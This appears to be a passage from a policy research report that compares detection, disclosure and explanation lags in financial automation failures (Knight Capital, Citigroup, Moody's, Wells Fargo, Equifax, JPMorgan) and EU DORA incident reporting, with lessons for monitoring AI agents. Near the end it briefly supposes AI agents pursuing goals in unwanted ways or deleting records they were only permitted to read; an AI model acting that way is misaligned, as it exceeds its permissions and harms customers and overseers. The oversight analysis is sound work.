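Knight's Power Peg function split a large customer order into small ones and sent them to exchanges, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would send orders without stopping.

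In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to send orders without limit. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg there as well.

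In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and lost more than $460 million getting out of them.

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this type of accident. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

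Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule. According to the SEC, the review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without assessing what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, apparently because of a drafting error that nobody noticed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

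### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

The Citigroup case began when a trader in London, who wanted to sell $58 million of European stocks, mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, gives a nearly minute-by-minute account in its *Final Notice* (2024).

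The trader checked a field that normally shows an order's total value. A data feed was down that morning, and the system filled in a price of minus 1. It multiplied this price by 58 million units to get minus 58 million, which looked like the expected value of the sale.

A warning box then listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

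| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| As typed | $444 billion |
| After fixed limits blocked 58 stocks | $196 billion |
| After the trading system refused 7 more | $189 billion |
| Left to sell after automatic controls suspended 242 more | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped about 94 percent of the order by value. The algorithm that executed the order limited the damage further because it was designed to spread sales over the whole day. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European stocks fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

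A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended a stock when its price moved too far, but the bank had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent at the start of the COVID pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

Human monitoring did little. The staff responsible for watching internal orders were on leave, and their replacements didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the replacements called other desks and read newswires to find out why. The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, about 11 minutes after the orders began to execute, and canceled them at 9:10. A second monitoring team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes later.

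In May 2024 the FCA fined the bank £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### The lags compared

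The table measures time to detection from the first harmful trades. It uses the first published version of Khandani and Lo's explanation and the official findings for Knight and Citigroup.

| Case | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Explanation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds, 2007 | Probably hours to days, as funds valued their holdings | About a week | About four months for a hypothesis; the seller remains unconfirmed |
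| Flash Crash, 2010 | Minutes | None; prices were public | 12 days for a preliminary report, 147 for the main one, almost five years for the spoofing charges |
| Knight, 2012 | Minutes to see the positions, about 45 to stop the orders | Minutes for the price moves, a day for the size of the loss | 14 months |
| Citigroup, 2022 | About 11 minutes | Minutes for the price moves, about a day for the bank's name | Two years |

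Detection looks much slower when measured from the underlying fault. The harm at Knight emerged within minutes, but the firm's dormant code had been defective for seven years, and an incomplete software installation had gone unnoticed for several days.

The explanation lags also make the public seem less informed than it was. Knight said almost immediately that new software was involved, and Citigroup admitted a trader's error. Investigators presumably understood most of each case well before they published, since the final documents had to wait for settlements. But another firm would need details such as the 97 emails and the missing limit in London to avoid the same failure, and those took 14 months and two years, respectively, to appear.

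### Why market failures surface in minutes

An exchange publishes prices and trades as they happen. Kirilenko and colleagues note that in the E-mini futures market, anyone can also see the buy and sell orders waiting at the ten price levels on either side of the last trade. If a program sells too much, it uses up the buy orders and pushes the price down while thousands of people with their own money at stake are watching.

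Each trade also has a counterparty that keeps its own record, so a bank can't undo a trade alone, whereas it can correct an entry in its own books without telling anyone. Because firms value their trading positions at current prices, a large mistake also appears in their own accounts the same day. The Citigroup trader discovered the error when a risk screen showed the position $800 million short and growing.

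Detection and disclosure happen through the market, so d and p in the visibility model are both close to 1 whatever the firm does. This holds only if the action affects a public price. Citigroup's erroneous $81 trillion credit in 2024 was nominally much larger than the 2022 basket, but it stayed inside the bank until the leak. A faulty internal risk model, such as the one JPMorgan used in 2012, also doesn't move prices directly.

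Whether outsiders notice a failure also depends on its size. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, it made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. A program that overpaid by a cent a share would cost its owner money for months without anyone outside noticing. Even when a failure moves prices, the movement doesn't identify who caused it. The public can't see who trades E-minis, so an observer on May 6 could have known within seconds that the market was failing without knowing whose program was responsible.

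### Did regulation or the market reveal them?

No supervisor discovered any of the four failures. The hedge funds saw their own losses, the whole market saw the Flash Crash, Knight's staff saw its positions, and the Citigroup trader saw the risk screen. The best comparison is between the hedge funds, which had few duties to any regulator, and Knight, which had many. Both failures became public quickly. The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for a year, but Knight had not complied with it. Compliance would probably have prevented the accident or made it much smaller, and the public would have seen less.

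One objection is that regulation created the market's transparency. US rules require exchanges and brokers to report stock trades for publication, and without those rules a bad trade might be as private as a bad loan. This is a good argument that disclosure rules can make a sector a leading indicator. It doesn't support the argument about banks' validation and confidential reporting, because an agent that handles disputed card payments, for example, has no public price feed to reveal its errors.

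Regulation made much more difference to the explanation. Investigators could compel Knight to hand over its emails and code history, whereas Khandani and Lo had to guess from the behavior of a simulated portfolio that there was a seller. Their first hypothesis appeared about as quickly as the agencies' report on the Flash Crash, and much sooner than the findings on Knight or Citigroup. In these cases, audit trails shortened the wait for a reliable explanation, but not for the first one. The 2007 failure still has no reliable explanation after 19 years.

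### What the failures changed

The most visible reform was to circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The market-wide breakers did not trigger during the Flash Crash of 2010, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Two weeks later the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks, and a pilot began in June. From 2013 the exchanges replaced those pauses with price bands outside which a stock can't trade, and lowered the first market-wide trigger from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. A breaker limits the harm from a faulty program and also lets everyone see that something is wrong, while most controls inside a bank only limit the harm.

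The difficulty of reconstructing May 6 also strengthened the case for the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC proposed that same month. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* argues that regulators could do little beyond this and the circuit breakers to prevent flash crashes. But an audit trail mainly helps after the event. The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012 but approved the exchanges' plan only in 2016, and brokers began reporting only in 2020. The trail leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini sales or Sarao's orders. It would have been more useful in 2007, when the unknown seller was trading stocks.

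The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity") in 2014, after Knight and a series of breakdowns at exchanges. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large alternative trading platforms to test their systems and plan for failures. They must notify the SEC of a significant disruption immediately, send a written report within 24 hours and generally inform affected members. This comes closer to mandatory incident reporting than the other reforms do, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary broker such as Knight. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

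The losses of August 2007 did not themselves lead to a comparable rule. After the wider financial crisis, Congress required most large hedge fund managers to register, and they now report confidentially to the SEC. The SEC could explain a similar episode more easily today, but outsiders might still have to rely on simulations to explain it.

Within four days, Citigroup had cut its internal limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5 percent price threshold. It added the missing limit on the value of a basket on May 13, completing the fix in 11 days. Other firms had to wait two years for regulators to publish a detailed account of the weaknesses Citigroup had fixed.

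### Fixed programs and AI agents

None of these programs chose its own course of action. The Flash Crash algorithm followed a rule about volume, Knight's router ran old code, and Citigroup's systems carried out a person's mistaken instruction. Investigators can expect the same result when they rerun a fixed program with the same inputs, but an AI agent may behave differently the second time, so explaining a failure could take longer even with a complete audit trail. Simulations of AI traders offer more direct evidence of how agents behave in markets than these failures do.

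Some of these weaknesses would carry over to AI agents, though. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails and Citigroup's trader skipped almost 700 warnings, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on people to review an agent's alerts. Knight also made things worse by trying to repair the system while it was still trading. The mutual fund company's algorithm, which sold all 75,000 contracts, resembles an agent that reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted.

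The larger problem is exposure. In the earlier invented example, finance gave the public the earliest warning only if sectors had equal exposure and failures were publicized immediately. Stock trading nearly met both conditions. Knight's router alone generated about 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed stocks, and large errors showed up in prices. Trading algorithms could therefore make finance a leading indicator for failures of fast automation. A bank that uses AI agents to process documents or answer customers meets neither condition, so how quickly trading failures surfaced is a poor guide to how quickly the bank's failures would surface.

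### The failures nobody heard about

The four cases are famous because they were visible, so they can't be used to estimate how many trading failures become public. The legal documents also describe smaller failures at the same firms, which allows a rough check.

In October 2011, according to the SEC, a trading desk at Knight forgot to remove the data from a weekend test and used it to generate real price quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders, and another system sent them ten months later.

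The PRA describes three earlier failures at Citigroup:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The bank bought 2 million shares in a closing auction without making the matching sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, at a cost of $2.7 million. | Staff, after the auction had closed |
| November 2020 | A software update applied price limits to the wrong orders and slowed their execution. The loss was minor. | The trader |
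| May 2021 | A program sent about 600 orders a second for one stock, more than a million in all. | The exchange |

Before the 2021 error, a software bug had switched off the control that should have caught the duplicate orders. The same control would have alerted the bank's monitors, so they got no alert and saw nothing until the exchange noticed. The 2018 error moved a public price, but an outsider would have seen only an odd closing price in one stock, so a failure that is visible to the market may still go unrecognized.

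None of these four incidents seems to have attracted public attention at the time. The official accounts appeared two to six years later, as background to the penalties for bigger failures, and might otherwise never have appeared. The public heard promptly about two of the six incidents at Knight and Citigroup discussed here. Six is a tiny sample, and the documents probably omit other incidents, but these cases suggest that even in trading, where prices are public, the failures that become known within minutes are mainly the very large ones.

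The supervisor, the PRA, saw more of the warning signs than the public did, and saw them earlier. In June 2018 Citigroup told the PRA that it was reviewing its controls after the error in May. The PRA criticized the bank's control environment again in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In August 2020 it also wrote to the firms it regulated about the industry's lack of progress on trading controls, and stressed automatic limits on large trades. In a self-assessment the following March, Citigroup found weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listed 59 actions to address them. For the PRA, the smaller failures and control gaps were therefore a leading indicator of the 2022 accident. They did not prevent it, because the bank had not finished the repairs. The public could not read the warnings until two years after the accident.

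## Credit model failures and how long they stayed hidden

Knight Capital's software failure became visible within minutes because it moved public prices. A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and outsiders usually don't see its output, which is recorded in a loan file. SR 11-7 fits credit models better than any other kind, and banks have long experience of checking them. Credit models are therefore a fairer test than trading algorithms of whether validation catches failures early.

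### Default models before the financial crisis

In the years before 2008, statistical models of mortgage default predicted far fewer defaults than occurred. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) traces much of the error to a change in how lenders behaved. The data cover US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and then securitized, or sold to investors in bundles. An earlier draft with the same title (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) describes the design and the errors in detail.

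A lender can use hard or soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, is easy to document and verify. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking questions, for example that the applicant's employer is about to close. It takes time to collect, and investors can't check it, so they won't pay more for a loan that comes with it. A lender that keeps its loans collects soft information because it bears the losses, but a lender that sells them has little reason to.

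Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for loans, and 15 of them are about to lose their jobs. A lender that keeps its loans finds and refuses most of the 15, while a lender that sells its loans approves everybody. Because the scores are identical, a model fitted on the first lender's loans will predict too few defaults among the second's.

Lenders securitized about 30 percent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Rajan and his coauthors fitted a standard default model on loans from 1997 to 2000, when the securitized share was still fairly low. They then used it unchanged to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default, and 13.9 percent did. The gap grew to 14.7 percentage points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 points for those made in 2006. Refitting the model each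 year on all earlier loans narrowed these gaps only to 8.3 and 15.1 points.

The pattern of errors supports their explanation. The model did worst on borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information matters most. From 2003 it also did worse on loans with little documentation from the borrower. When the researchers repeated the exercise within the earlier period, predicting defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was about zero. Falling house prices do not fully account for the error, since about half of it remained even when the researchers gave a regularly refitted model the actual future path of prices.

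Securitization can't fully explain these failures, though. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including years when the private securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. The models still failed whenever the economy changed. A model fitted on home purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults among loans from 2007, and one fitted on 2007 loans predicted 363 percent too many among loans from 2015. The random forest, a machine-learning method, was generally less accurate than the traditional method. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to shifts in how borrowers' characteristics relate to later changes in their incomes and home values.

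On either account, a validator who tested the model on past loans would have had little reason to reject it. Both studies used a kind of model that, by construction, predicts the correct total number of defaults on the loans it was fitted to. The error shows up only in later loans, and it takes time to appear. The last loans of 2004 completed their two years in December 2006. By then, lenders had already made the loans of 2005 and 2006, for which the model's errors were about two and three times as large.

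An attentive lender could have known sooner, because loans made in 2001 were already defaulting more often than the researchers' own model predicted, but the researchers had hindsight. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007. Market prices of subprime securities had already been falling since July.

### Moody's, 2006 to 2008

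Moody's, a competitor of Standard & Poor's, made a simpler mistake. In 2006 it built a model to rate constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), a new type of investment. A CPDO's issuer sold insurance against defaults by large companies, using leverage to increase its income, and aimed to pay investors two percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate for ten years. Moody's gave the first CPDO notes its highest rating, Aaa, that September, and rated notes from 11 more issuers by the end of the year.

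In January 2007, according to a later SEC investigation (2010), a Moody's analyst in New York was working on a similar deal with an investment bank, whose own model gave different results. The analyst traced the difference to a coding error in Moody's model. The error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale, for 11 of the 12 issuers. Investors had put just under $1 billion into the affected notes.

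Moody's corrected the code on February 12, 2007, but did not change the ratings. A member of the rating committee wrote in an internal email that it was preferable to minimize the effect on ratings rather than "allow for the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April, the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. The notes were performing well, so Moody's could not have justified a downgrade without announcing the error. The committee also wanted to avoid validating a competitor's criticism of Moody's CPDO ratings.

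In January 2008 the committee began to downgrade the notes after all, citing market conditions. The public learned of the error on May 20, when the Financial Times reported it based on internal documents. Six weeks later Moody's confirmed that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors. The SEC did not bring a fraud case, because the committee had met in Europe and it was unclear whether US law applied.

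### Wells Fargo, 2010 to 2018

A homeowner who falls behind on a mortgage can ask the bank for a modification, such as a lower interest rate or a longer term. Wells Fargo used a software tool to decide who qualified. The tool overstated the attorneys' fees the bank would incur in a foreclosure, which sometimes made qualified borrowers appear not to qualify.

Wells Fargo disclosed the error in a quarterly report on August 3, 2018. It had wrongly denied mortgage modifications to about 625 customers and foreclosed on about 400 of them, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018). In November, Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had raised the numbers to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures and dated the problem from March 2010 to April 2018. Its August report had said it corrected the error in October 2015.

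Wells Fargo had known about the fault since late 2013, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bank reviewed the issue, concluded that no borrower had lost a modification because of it, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked. The order puts compensation at about $77.2 million for roughly 3,200 mortgage accounts, a broader group than the 870 because it includes other incorrect outcomes. The bank had first set aside $8 million, according to *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a page from a law firm that represented customers. Wells Fargo settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the findings.

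During these years, outsiders were checking for almost exactly this kind of mistake. A 2012 court settlement over foreclosure abuses required Wells Fargo to have a sample of its loans tested every quarter, first by an internal group independent of the mortgage business and then by accountants working for a court-appointed monitor. One test, called "incorrect modification denial", allowed errors in up to 5 percent of the sampled loans. The bank passed it in late 2012, according to the monitor's *Compliance Scorecard* (2014), and again in both quarters covered by Smith (2015), *Monitor's Report Regarding Compliance by Defendants Wells Fargo & Company*. In each of those two quarters, the internal group tested 493 loans and the accountants rechecked about 300 of them.

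If the reviewers took the attorneys' fees from the bank's own tool, they would have repeated its mistake. But even if they recalculated every fee, the bank could still have passed. The 870 wrong denials come to about 27 a quarter. If Wells Fargo turned down 10,000 applications a quarter (an invented figure), a sample of 493 denials would contain one or two wrong ones, and the bank would fail only if there were at least 25. A 5 percent threshold can expose widespread carelessness, but not a rare error, even one that causes people to lose their homes. The tests did catch a more common problem in late 2012, when Wells Fargo missed deadlines for collecting documents in 7.84 percent of the sampled cases.

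### Equifax, spring 2022

Equifax is one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States, which collect people's borrowing records and sell reports and scores to lenders. From March 17 to April 6, 2022, a coding error caused an old server to miscalculate some of the inputs to its credit scores, such as how many times a person had recently applied for credit. Equifax began telling lenders in May, and its chief executive mentioned the problem at an investor conference in June. Most people first heard of it on August 2, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had sent lenders wrong scores for millions of consumers.

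Equifax replied that most scores had not changed and that fewer than 300,000 people had seen a shift of 25 points or more. It said the underlying credit reports were correct, so a consumer who checked their report would have found nothing wrong. A Florida woman who sued that week said her score had been 130 points too low, and she had lost a car loan and taken a more expensive one. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over several failings, including the faulty code.

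### JPMorgan, 2012

The JPMorgan case involved a trading portfolio, but it is the most direct test of validation because SR 11-7 was already in force and the bank's validators had approved the model. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large "synthetic credit portfolio" of contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The bank limited the portfolio's value at risk (VaR), the daily loss it expected to exceed on only about one day in 20.

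In January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. At the end of the month, the bank's Model Review Group approved a new VaR model, which cut the office's reported risk from $132 million to $66 million overnight. The breach disappeared, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

A task force at the bank described the model's faults in January 2013. Staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in an interest rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change of 10 is 9.5 percent of the average (105) but only 4.8 percent of the sum (210). The error halved the measured volatility and made the portfolio look safer than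 it was.

The office pressed the Model Review Group to finish quickly, and the group required only limited testing against past results. The group knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate them, but the office never did. A Senate investigation found in March 2013 that the OCC had received notice of both the breach and the new model in January 2012 but asked no questions at the time.

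The public learned about the trades before it learned about the model. The positions were so large that other traders noticed them, and the press reported on the "London Whale" in early April. On May 10, JPMorgan announced that it had lost about $2 billion and had gone back to the old VaR model. Under the old model, the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, almost twice the $67 million the bank had published four weeks earlier.

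### From weeks to years

The table measures the detection lag from the first use of the faulty model or code.

| Case | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Explanation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | About 4 months | 16 months | 6 weeks for the firm's account, 27 months for the SEC's |
| Wells Fargo | More than 3 years to notice the fault, 8 to recognize the harm | Nearly 5 years from the first discovery, 5 months from the second | None for the basic cause, more than 4 years for the regulator's account |
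| Equifax | At most 3 weeks | About 1 month for lenders, 4 for the general public | None for the basic cause, 29 months for the regulator's findings |
| JPMorgan | About 3 months | Probably days to weeks | 8 months |

Public explanations of credit model failures took about as long as those of trading failures. The earlier lags were longer than in trading, where they ran to minutes or days. The table leaves out faults that nobody found, so the true average lags are probably longer.

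### Why these failures surface slowly

When a bank makes a loan it should have refused, the mistake may stay hidden for years, until the borrower stops paying. A wrongly refused loan is even harder to detect, because there is no repayment record to compare with the model's prediction. Outcomes analysis can show that a model is too lenient, but it cannot by itself show that a model is too strict. At Wells Fargo, the outcomes could even have seemed to confirm that the tool was right, since many of the borrowers it rejected later lost their homes.

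Rejected applicants are no better placed to spot the error. US lenders generally have to give the main reasons for refusing credit, but a reason such as "insufficient income" doesn't show whether the calculation behind it was right. One couple learned why Wells Fargo had turned them down only when the bank sent them a letter and a check for $15,000, according to *Our Clients, Who Lost Home to Wells Fargo Software Glitch*, another page from the same law firm. Some people affected by an error never receive a decision they could appeal. The CFPB found that from 2013 to 2018 Wells Fargo mistakenly recorded about 190 living borrowers as dead and so never considered them for a type of modification that needed no application.

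Harm that is spread thinly also attracts little attention. The 870 wrong denials amount to about nine a month nationwide. Small charges can stay hidden even when far more people pay them. According to the same CFPB order, Wells Fargo sometimes entered the wrong date, or no date, when it let car buyers postpone a payment. The mistake led to $26.5 million in unjustified late fees between 2011 and 2019, but only about $39 for each of 688,000 accounts. Few people will spend an afternoon disputing $39, and those who do will probably get a refund without anyone looking for a pattern.

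If customers can't see an error, the firm largely decides when the public hears of it. It has reasons to wait, because disclosure exposes it to lawsuits, compensation claims and questions about its other models. Moody's kept quiet for 16 months to protect its reputation, until a leak made the error public. At JPMorgan, disclosure took weeks at most, because the portfolio's losses were too large to hide and market participants already knew about the trades.

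These causes explain a long delay in disclosure better than they explain Wells Fargo's first discovery of the error. In 2013 the bank knew the fees were wrong and could have recalculated every denied application. An inflated fee changes the decision only for borrowers close to the cutoff, so a review of a few typical files might well have found no harm. *Plaintiffs' Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) blames inadequate testing and auditing, but these are allegations by people suing the bank.

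### The Apple Card alarm

Public alarm about a credit model can also come quickly and turn out to be mostly wrong. On November 7, 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap. Within days, the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

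In March 2021, the department reported that it had analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who shared their finances could still have different credit histories, for example because one was only an authorized user on the other's cards. The department did criticize the bank's customer service and how it explained its decisions.

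This alarm came so fast because a married couple can compare two decisions about similar finances, which a single applicant can't do, and because Hansson had a large following. Neither fact has much to do with whether a model is faulty. Public complaints are therefore a poor way for forecasters to count lending failures, since they would have included the Apple Card in 2019 and left out Wells Fargo.

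The card did have a serious problem that attracted far less attention. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million, partly because Apple had failed to send Goldman tens of thousands of transaction disputes from customers.

### What validation caught, missed and delayed

Checks before use stopped none of the four faults. Moody's found its error in a way that resembles a step SR 11-7 later recommended to banks, comparing a model's output with an alternative model's. Comparison works well against coding errors because two teams rarely make the same one. Moody's made the comparison by chance, and only after rating notes from 12 issuers. It then corrected the code within weeks, but the ratings stayed wrong because nobody who wanted to change them had enough influence.

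At JPMorgan, validation may have done harm. A model that gives half the usual risk figure should make a validator suspicious, particularly when the department asking for it has just exceeded its limit. Instead, the Model Review Group approved the model, which allowed the traders to take more risk with the bank's apparent permission. This was more a failure to follow SR 11-7 than a flaw in it, since the review fell well short of effective challenge. But it shows that a model's approved status in an inventory is weak evidence that anyone challenged the model.

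Equifax's error was in producing the scores, so a lender could have validated the scoring model perfectly and still received wrong scores in March 2022. The error went undetected for three weeks or less, the shortest lag of the four. Ongoing monitoring is the relevant safeguard. A lender that tracked its applicants' average score each day might have noticed a large error sooner, but perhaps not one that left most scores unchanged.

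The Wells Fargo error was in a calculation of legal fees. The narrower definition of a model in the revised guidance of April 2026 may no longer cover such calculations, so a bank could reasonably leave a similar tool out of its model inventory today.

Defenders of validation can fairly reply that a failure validators catch before deployment leaves no public trace. Suppose one bank builds 100 faulty models and its validators stop 95 of them, while another builds five and its validators stop none. Both end up with five failures, and an outsider can't tell which bank has the better validators. Picking four known failures that validation missed therefore proves very little about how often it works. A fair test would count the models that validators reject or send back for repair, but those records belong to banks and their supervisors.

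The reply is a convincing defense of validation, but it weakens the case that finance is a leading indicator for the public. If validators stop most faulty models without publicity, finance has fewer visible failures, and outsiders learn nothing from the models that were stopped. The reply also applies better to some faults than others. A second team can find a wrong formula before launch, but no test on past loans could fully reveal that lenders were about to stop asking about applicants' jobs.

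### Agent tasks that resemble credit decisions

Several jobs a bank or insurer might give an AI agent resemble credit decisions in that the result arrives late or never, and the person affected can't see how the agent made the decision.

| Task | Mistake that could stay hidden | Mistake that someone would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a loan file | Misreading a pay slip and recommending refusal | Sending one applicant's documents to another |
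| Settling an insurance claim | Paying a few hundred dollars too little | Rejecting a large claim that the customer contests |
| Reviewing a money-laundering alert | Closing an alert about a real criminal | Freezing an innocent customer's account |

Compliance alerts may be the worst case, because a bank rarely learns whether a customer it cleared was laundering money. A reviewer could check a sample of the closed alerts, but would often have only the same incomplete evidence as the agent.

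Even a mistake that customers notice at once can continue for years. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag suspicious deposits for employees to review, and that the bank typically responded by freezing all of the customer's accounts. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average. The practice lasted from at least 2011 until October 2016 and affected more than a million people. Each customer saw only their own freeze and could not tell whether it was a mistake or a justified precaution.

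Agents could make such failures easier to find in one respect, because they can record their reasons for every decision for a reviewer to read. But their mistakes may be harder to count and correct. The Wells Fargo tool applied the same wrong formula to everyone, so once the bank understood the error, it could rerun the calculation to identify the people it had harmed. An agent that misreads one pay slip in 500 may make a different mistake each time. To find everyone affected, the bank would have to review the files again one by one, using people or another agent that makes its own mistakes.

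## What mandatory incident reports show

Most of the failures described so far became public through market prices, leaks or legal cases. A duty to report incidents should reveal failures without relying on any of these. Financial firms in the European Union have had a broad reporting duty since January 17, 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect.

### What European firms must report

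DORA covers banks, insurers, payment companies, trading venues and most other financial firms. The first annual results appear in the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) from the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets. ICT stands for information and communication technology.

Under DORA, an incident is an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. An agent that deletes customer records fits this definition, but one that misreads pay slips and recommends refusing loans might not, because the bank's systems and data stay intact and the service keeps running.

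Firms have to report only major incidents. To count as major, an incident must affect a critical service and either involve a successful malicious intrusion or cross at least two of the thresholds simplified in the table below.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10 percent of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10 percent of daily transactions |
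| Reputation | Media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients, for example |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a critical service |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data | Significant harm to the availability, accuracy or confidentiality of critical data |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Suppose 2 million clients use a bank's refund service, and an AI agent sends 3,000 of them the wrong amount over a month. The bank loses €90,000, and few clients complain. The failure crosses only the threshold for duration, so the bank doesn't have to report it. If the bank lost €110,000 instead, the failure would cross two thresholds and count as major, provided that refunds were a critical service.

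The firm sends its national supervisor an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the notice. The final report, due a month after the latest intermediate report, gives the root cause, the remedy and the cost. A supervisor could therefore have the firm's explanation about five weeks after the firm notices the problem, whereas the public waited 14 months for the details of Knight Capital's failure.

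### The first year's results

Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Banks reported more than 60 percent of the incidents (0.57 per bank), and payment companies reported another 16 percent (0.23 per company). A failure at a third party, such as a software vendor, caused 29 percent of all incidents. Firms described 51 percent as system failures and 10 percent as cybersecurity incidents, although they could choose more than one type.

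These figures cover only incidents for which the firm had filed a final report by February 5, 2026. The authorities therefore left out roughly 600 incidents, about 15 percent of those that firms had initially reported. Some of these may turn out not to have been major. For others, the firm was probably still trying to establish the cause. Failures of AI agents could easily fall into this second group, because they can be hard to reproduce.

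Most reported incidents seem to have been disruptions that someone noticed quickly. Firms usually classified an incident as major because of how long it lasted and how many clients, counterparties or transactions it affected. Even so, almost 60 percent of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. Nearly 40 percent of the reports gave no costs, but the authorities suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time.

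The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms contained the harm by detecting incidents early. This is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if the reporting thresholds covered many outages that were never likely to harm anyone. The authorities also warn that a large number of incidents doesn't indicate weakness, yet they take the small number of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that safeguards work. A low count could also mean that firms miss some attacks or label them as something else.

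### Could the form record an AI agent?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out the form for these reports. In the final report, a firm chooses from five broad causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. The form divides these into 28 narrower causes, some with further subdivisions, and none of them mentions AI.

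A bank can still record that an AI agent was at fault by choosing "other" and naming the cause in a text field. There is also a separate field for the sequence of events. But the bank doesn't have to mention AI, and it could classify the same failure in several ways if, for example, an agent deleted customer records that it was only meant to read.

| What the bank considers the cause | Category it might choose |
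|---|---|
| The agent had permission to delete records | Process failure: identity and access management |
| Nobody had tested the agent on this task | Process failure: insufficient software testing |
| The agent misinterpreted clear instructions | System failure: other |
| An employee gave the agent the wrong instructions | Human error: mistake |
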